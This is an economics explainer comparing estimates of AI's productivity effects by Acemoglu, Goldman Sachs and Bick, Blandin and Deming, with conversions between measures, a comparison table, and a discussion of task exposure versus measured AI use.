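Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, expects AI to raise productivity by less than 1 percent over ten years. In 2023 Goldman Sachs forecast that AI could add about 1.5 percentage points to productivity growth every year for a decade. Bick, Blandin and Deming's original estimate was 0.125 to 0.875 percent. The three figures measure different things, although this one looks close to Acemoglu's and much smaller than Goldman's.

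Bick, Blandin and Deming estimated the effect of the AI that people were already using in August 2024, while Acemoglu and Goldman Sachs forecast the effect of wider use in the future. Goldman's figure is also a growth rate, so it has to be converted to a change in the level of productivity before it can be compared with Bick, Blandin and Deming's estimate. An extra 1.5 points of growth a year would leave productivity about 16 percent higher after a decade.

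Goldman's forecast and the 2024 estimate are both for labor productivity, while Acemoglu's forecast is for total factor productivity (TFP), or output per unit of labor and capital combined. Saving labor raises TFP only in proportion to the labor share. With the share of 0.57 that Acemoglu used, and that Bick, Blandin and Deming also used in February 2025, saving 1 percent of working time raises TFP by 0.57 percent. Forecasts of GDP are even harder to compare, because GDP also depends on how many hours people work and how much firms invest.

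### Acemoglu's calculation

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, uses a version of Hulten's theorem. It implies that if AI makes particular tasks cheaper, the effect on the whole economy is roughly those tasks' share of all costs times the average saving on them. For example, if a task makes up 10 percent of all costs and becomes 20 percent cheaper, the economy saves 2 percent.

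Bick and colleagues cite the inputs from the 2024 version of his paper:

4.6% of tasks × 27% labor cost saving × 0.57 labor share = 0.7%

The 4.6 percent is Acemoglu's estimate, based on expert assessments, of the share of all tasks, weighted by wages, for which AI can be adopted. The 27 percent comes from experiments. In the published version, Acemoglu estimates that TFP will rise by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year.

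Acemoglu considers even that too high, because the early experiments tested tasks that are easy to learn. Some of AI's later effects will have to come from harder tasks, where the right decision depends on context and there is no objective measure of success to learn from. Allowing for these harder tasks, he predicts a gain of less than 0.53 percent. This objection applies less to the later estimates by Bick, Blandin and Deming, because workers report the time they saved on whatever they used AI for, easy or hard.

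Multiplying the 2024 estimate by the same labor share of 0.57 gives a TFP gain of 0.07 to 0.50 percent from AI use at that time. If use doubled within a decade, as Bick, Blandin and Deming tentatively suggested, the range would be 0.14 to 1.0 percent, which includes Acemoglu's 0.66 percent. This confirmation is only partly independent, because the gains of 25 and 27 percent used in the two estimates both come from the early experiments and were bound to be similar. The shares of work come from separate sources, a survey and expert judgment, but doubling the surveyed share gives a range of 1 to 7 percent, which is too wide to test Acemoglu's forecast of 4.6 percent.

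### Why is 1.1 percent more than 0.7?

The February 2025 estimate of 1.1 percent, based on the time workers said they had saved, already includes the labor share. Bick and colleagues explain the difference from Acemoglu's 0.7 percent in two steps:

- If the gain per assisted hour were 27 percent instead of 33, their estimate would fall from 1.1 to 0.9 percent.
- If AI also assisted 4.6 percent of work instead of 5.7, it would fall to 0.7 percent.

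This breakdown directly compares Acemoglu's 27 percent cut in labor cost with Bick and colleagues' 33 percent gain in output per hour, although the two are different measures. A 27 percent cut in labor cost corresponds to a 37 percent rise in output per hour, and tasks that used to fill 4.6 percent of working time would then fill about 3.4 percent. Acemoglu's gain in output per assisted hour is therefore slightly higher than Bick and colleagues', and the whole difference between the two overall estimates comes from how much work AI assists.

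The 5.7 percent figure is also puzzling. It is the midpoint of the wage-weighted range for the assisted share, yet it is higher than the top of the unweighted range, 5.4 percent. Weighting by wages raised reported time savings by about a third, from 1.4 to 1.9 percent. If it had raised the assisted share by the same proportion, the midpoint would be about 4.5 percent, almost exactly Acemoglu's figure. So the February 2025 data don't establish whether the two estimates differ because of how much AI is used or how much it helps.

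The difference in timing matters more. Acemoglu spreads his gain over ten years, whereas Bick, Blandin and Deming estimate that theirs was possible with the AI use of late 2024. If their estimate is taken at face value, the American economy had passed his ten-year forecast about two years after ChatGPT appeared. But a moderately lower estimate would remove the conflict. If workers turned 60 percent of the time they reported saving into extra output, the gain would be 0.66 percent.

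### Goldman Sachs's forecast

Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues at Goldman Sachs based *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* (March 2023) on O\*NET, a US database of what people do in more than 900 occupations. They judged that generative AI could take over 13 of the database's 39 kinds of work activity, including gathering information, analyzing data and scheduling.

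O\*NET also rates difficulty from 1 to 7, and Goldman assumed AI could do tasks up to level 4. These include reviewing a budget or completing tax forms for a small business, but not studying international tax law, which is level 6. Goldman ruled out automation in jobs that involve a lot of outdoor or physical work. On these assumptions, AI could do a quarter of current US work. The share ranges from 46 percent in office and administrative support to 1 percent in the cleaning and maintenance of buildings and grounds.

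Goldman estimated the effects on two groups of workers rather than simply multiplying that quarter by a gain per task. It assumed that AI would fully displace about 7 percent of workers, most of whom would find other jobs that were only slightly less productive. Their new output would add to the work that AI had taken over. A further 63 percent would keep their jobs and become more productive. Goldman based the size of their gain on five studies of firms that had adopted earlier kinds of AI, where the median increase in annual productivity growth was 2.6 percentage points.

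That evidence is weaker than the experiments behind the other estimates, because early adopters may already be better run or growing faster. Goldman also warns that results for older AI are hard to extrapolate. It found some support in history, since productivity growth also rose by about 1.5 points a year in the ten years after the booms from electric motors and personal computers began.

Those booms started about 20 years after the technology appeared, when roughly half of American businesses had adopted it. Goldman's ten years likewise begin when about half of businesses use generative AI, but Goldman did not predict when that would happen. Whether the ten years have begun depends on whether one counts workers or firms. About 45 percent of workers used generative AI for their jobs in May 2026, but Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve find that most firms use AI lightly or not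 at all.

Hatzius and colleagues also tested how much the result depends on their assumptions. If AI could only do tasks no harder than skimming a short article for its main point, it would add 0.3 percentage points a year. If it could do tasks as hard as analyzing the cost of medical care at every US hospital, it would add 2.9 points. Spreading the gains over 20 years instead of ten would halve the annual figure. Goldman left AI out of its baseline economic forecasts at the time because it considered the uncertainty too great.

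A gain of 16 percent means that the same output takes 14 percent less labor. If all of that saving came from the exposed quarter of work, AI would have to cut the time for those tasks by about 55 percent, twice Acemoglu's 27 percent. The difference in the share of work is even larger, with Goldman's 25 percent more than five times Acemoglu's 4.6 percent. Using Goldman's share in Acemoglu's formula and keeping his other numbers gives 25% × 27% × 0.57 = 3.8 percent over ten years, compared with his 0.7 percent.

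According to MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula as Acemoglu in 2024 but reached a very different conclusion because they chose different inputs.

Goldman Sachs' *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027* keeps the estimate that AI could automate about a quarter of work in advanced economies. It expects a measurable effect on US GDP from 2027 and a boost to annual growth of 0.4 percentage points by 2034. This is far below Goldman's 2023 figure of 1.5 points, but Goldman has not necessarily become less optimistic, because the new figure is for GDP growth by 2034 and the 2023 figure is an average over a decade of widespread use.

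More recent reports of Goldman's views are mixed. In June, *Goldman's chief economist optimistic on AI impact on growth* (Fitzgerald and Massoud, 2026) reported the bank's confidence. By October, the headline of Lichtenberg (2026) was less optimistic: *AI's boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says*. AI can boost the economy through spending on data centers as well as through higher productivity, so a peak in one would not rule out later gains in the other.

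### The estimates side by side

The last column of the table uses a labor share to make the estimates roughly comparable as TFP gains. The conversion is only approximate for the two largest estimates. The gains per task for Goldman and the occupation model are calculated from their other figures.

| Estimate | What it measures | Horizon | Share of work | Gain per task | Result | With labor share |
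|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate, September 2024 | Labor productivity | Use in August 2024 | 0.5–3.5% of hours | 25% more output | 0.125–0.875% | 0.07–0.50% |
| Bick and colleagues, February 2025 | Output with unchanged hours and capital | Use in November 2024 | 5.7% of hours, wage-weighted | 33% more output | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Acemoglu | TFP | Ten years | 4.6% of tasks | 27% lower labor cost | At most 0.66%; under 0.53% with harder tasks | Same |
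| Hatzius and colleagues | Labor productivity | Ten years from wide adoption | 25% of tasks | About 55% less time | 1.5 points a year, or 16% | About 9% |
| Occupation model, measured use | Labor productivity | Use in 2025 | 5.0% of hours | 40% more output | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Occupation model, potential use | Labor productivity | No date | 34.0% of hours | 80% more output | 27.2% | About 15% |

### Task exposure and actual use

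Acemoglu and Goldman both start from task exposure, a prediction of which work tasks AI could speed up. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, set out a formula that connects exposure with the use they measure. For each task, they multiply three numbers and then add up the results:

task's share of all work × share of workers who use AI for it × gain when they do

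Suppose a task makes up 10 percent of work and AI raises output on it by 50 percent. Productivity in the whole economy rises by 5 percent if everyone uses AI for the task, but by 1 percent if one worker in five does. An exposure score predicts the gain from using AI but not how many people will use it.

In four surveys from August 2025 to May 2026, Bick and colleagues showed workers up to ten tasks typical of their occupation and asked which ones they did and which they regularly did with AI. They call the pattern "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations, more than 20 percent of workers used AI, but no task had more than 70 percent of the people who did it using AI. For the most popular task, reading documents for technical information, the share was 61 percent.

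Exposure scores predict how much workers in an occupation use AI only moderately well. The six scores that Bick and colleagues compared with actual use explain between 5 and 53 percent of the differences between occupations. The mismatch is clearest in office work. Goldman Sachs rated 46 percent of office and administrative work as exposed, compared with 29 percent of computer and mathematical work. In the 2025 surveys, however, only 27 percent of office and administrative workers used AI for their jobs, compared with 63 percent of computer and mathematical workers. Among receptionists and information clerks, the rate was under 8 percent. Bick and colleagues suggest that clerical workers may have fewer technical skills and face stricter data privacy rules, while people with more freedom in their jobs find it easier to start using AI.

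A preliminary model that Bick and colleagues presented in November 2025 shows how much this gap between exposure and use matters. The model divides every job into "generic" work, which AI can do, and "nuanced" work, which AI cannot. Workers use AI for the generic part if it is more productive at that work than they are. The share of people in an occupation who use AI therefore indicates how good AI is at the generic work, and the hours users spend with AI indicate how much generic work there is.

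They first fitted the model to the 2025 surveys, in which 34.9 percent of workers used AI and 5.0 percent of all work time involved it. In the model, this much AI use raises labor productivity by 2.0 percent, or 1.2 percent after adjusting for the labor share.

They then replaced the measured amount of generic work with exposure scores by Tyna Eloundou and others, who judged which tasks a model with GPT-4's abilities could make at least twice as fast. They also set AI's productivity at 2.0 in every occupation, about twice that of a typical worker at generic work. In this version, 90.8 percent of workers use AI, it takes up 34.0 percent of work time, and labor productivity rises by 27.2 percent.

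In the model, someone who spends a fraction *a* of working time on generic work, and becomes *k* times as productive at it, produces *k*<sup>*a*</sup> times as much overall. If 90.8 percent of workers account for the AI time, each spends about 37 percent of their hours using AI. Doubling their productivity in those hours multiplies their output by 2<sup>0.37</sup>, or about 1.3. A gain of about 30 percent for nine workers in ten raises the whole workforce's output by roughly 27 percent.

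Most of the increase from 2.0 to 27.2 percent comes from wider use. Work time with AI rises nearly sevenfold, while the gain per assisted hour doubles, from 40 to 80 percent. If use widened this much but the gain per assisted hour stayed at 40 percent, productivity would rise by about 14 percent.

Bick and colleagues call these results "very preliminary". Their model does not let workers change occupation, and it assumes that a worker always has to operate the AI, so no job can be completely automated. The 27.2 percent is the effect they calculate for near-universal use, but they do not estimate when that would happen or explain how firms would get there.

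### Measured use or future potential?

Measured use is a much better guide to the effect of AI so far than exposure scores, which count gains that nobody has yet obtained. Its weakness as a forecast for the next decade is that it holds both the technology and people's habits fixed. The exposure scores by Eloundou and others have a similar problem, since they are based on the abilities of GPT-4, and the AI systems of 2026 can do considerably more.

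Use may also spread even if AI doesn't improve further. Bick and colleagues find that experienced users apply it to more tasks, and that people whose jobs lead them to use it at work are more likely to use it at home. They think workers may learn to use AI on the tasks where the benefit is clearest and then try it on others. But among people who use AI for work, average weekly hours of use have been flat since November 2024, so total hours have grown mainly because of new users.

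Acemoglu's forecast of how much workers would use AI already looks too low. He expected AI to be used in 4.6 percent of tasks within ten years, and those tasks would fill about 3.4 percent of work hours once AI had sped them up. By May 2026, according to the FRED Blog, workers were using AI in 6.3 percent of their hours. His forecast of the total productivity gain could still be right if the gain per hour in ordinary jobs is well below what the experiments found, or if much of the saved time never becomes output.

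*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Acemoglu's calculation leaves out the most important ways AI could raise productivity, such as by advancing research. It contends that the growth rate of productivity could double if AI let more scientific fields make progress by using large amounts of computing power. The objection applies equally to the estimates by Bick, Blandin and Deming, because a new drug or material that AI helped to discover could raise productivity for years without saving its discoverers many hours.

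Large forecasts have the opposite weakness, because they depend on adoption that has not happened. AI may be able to do a quarter of American work, but firms still have to find profitable uses, reorganize jobs and deal with confidential data. Lichtenberg reports that the investment firm Apollo found "zero financial payoff" from AI outside Big Tech. Profits are an imperfect measure of productivity, since competition can force firms to pass the gains on to customers, but an extra 1.5 percentage points of productivity growth a year would be hard to miss in company accounts for long.
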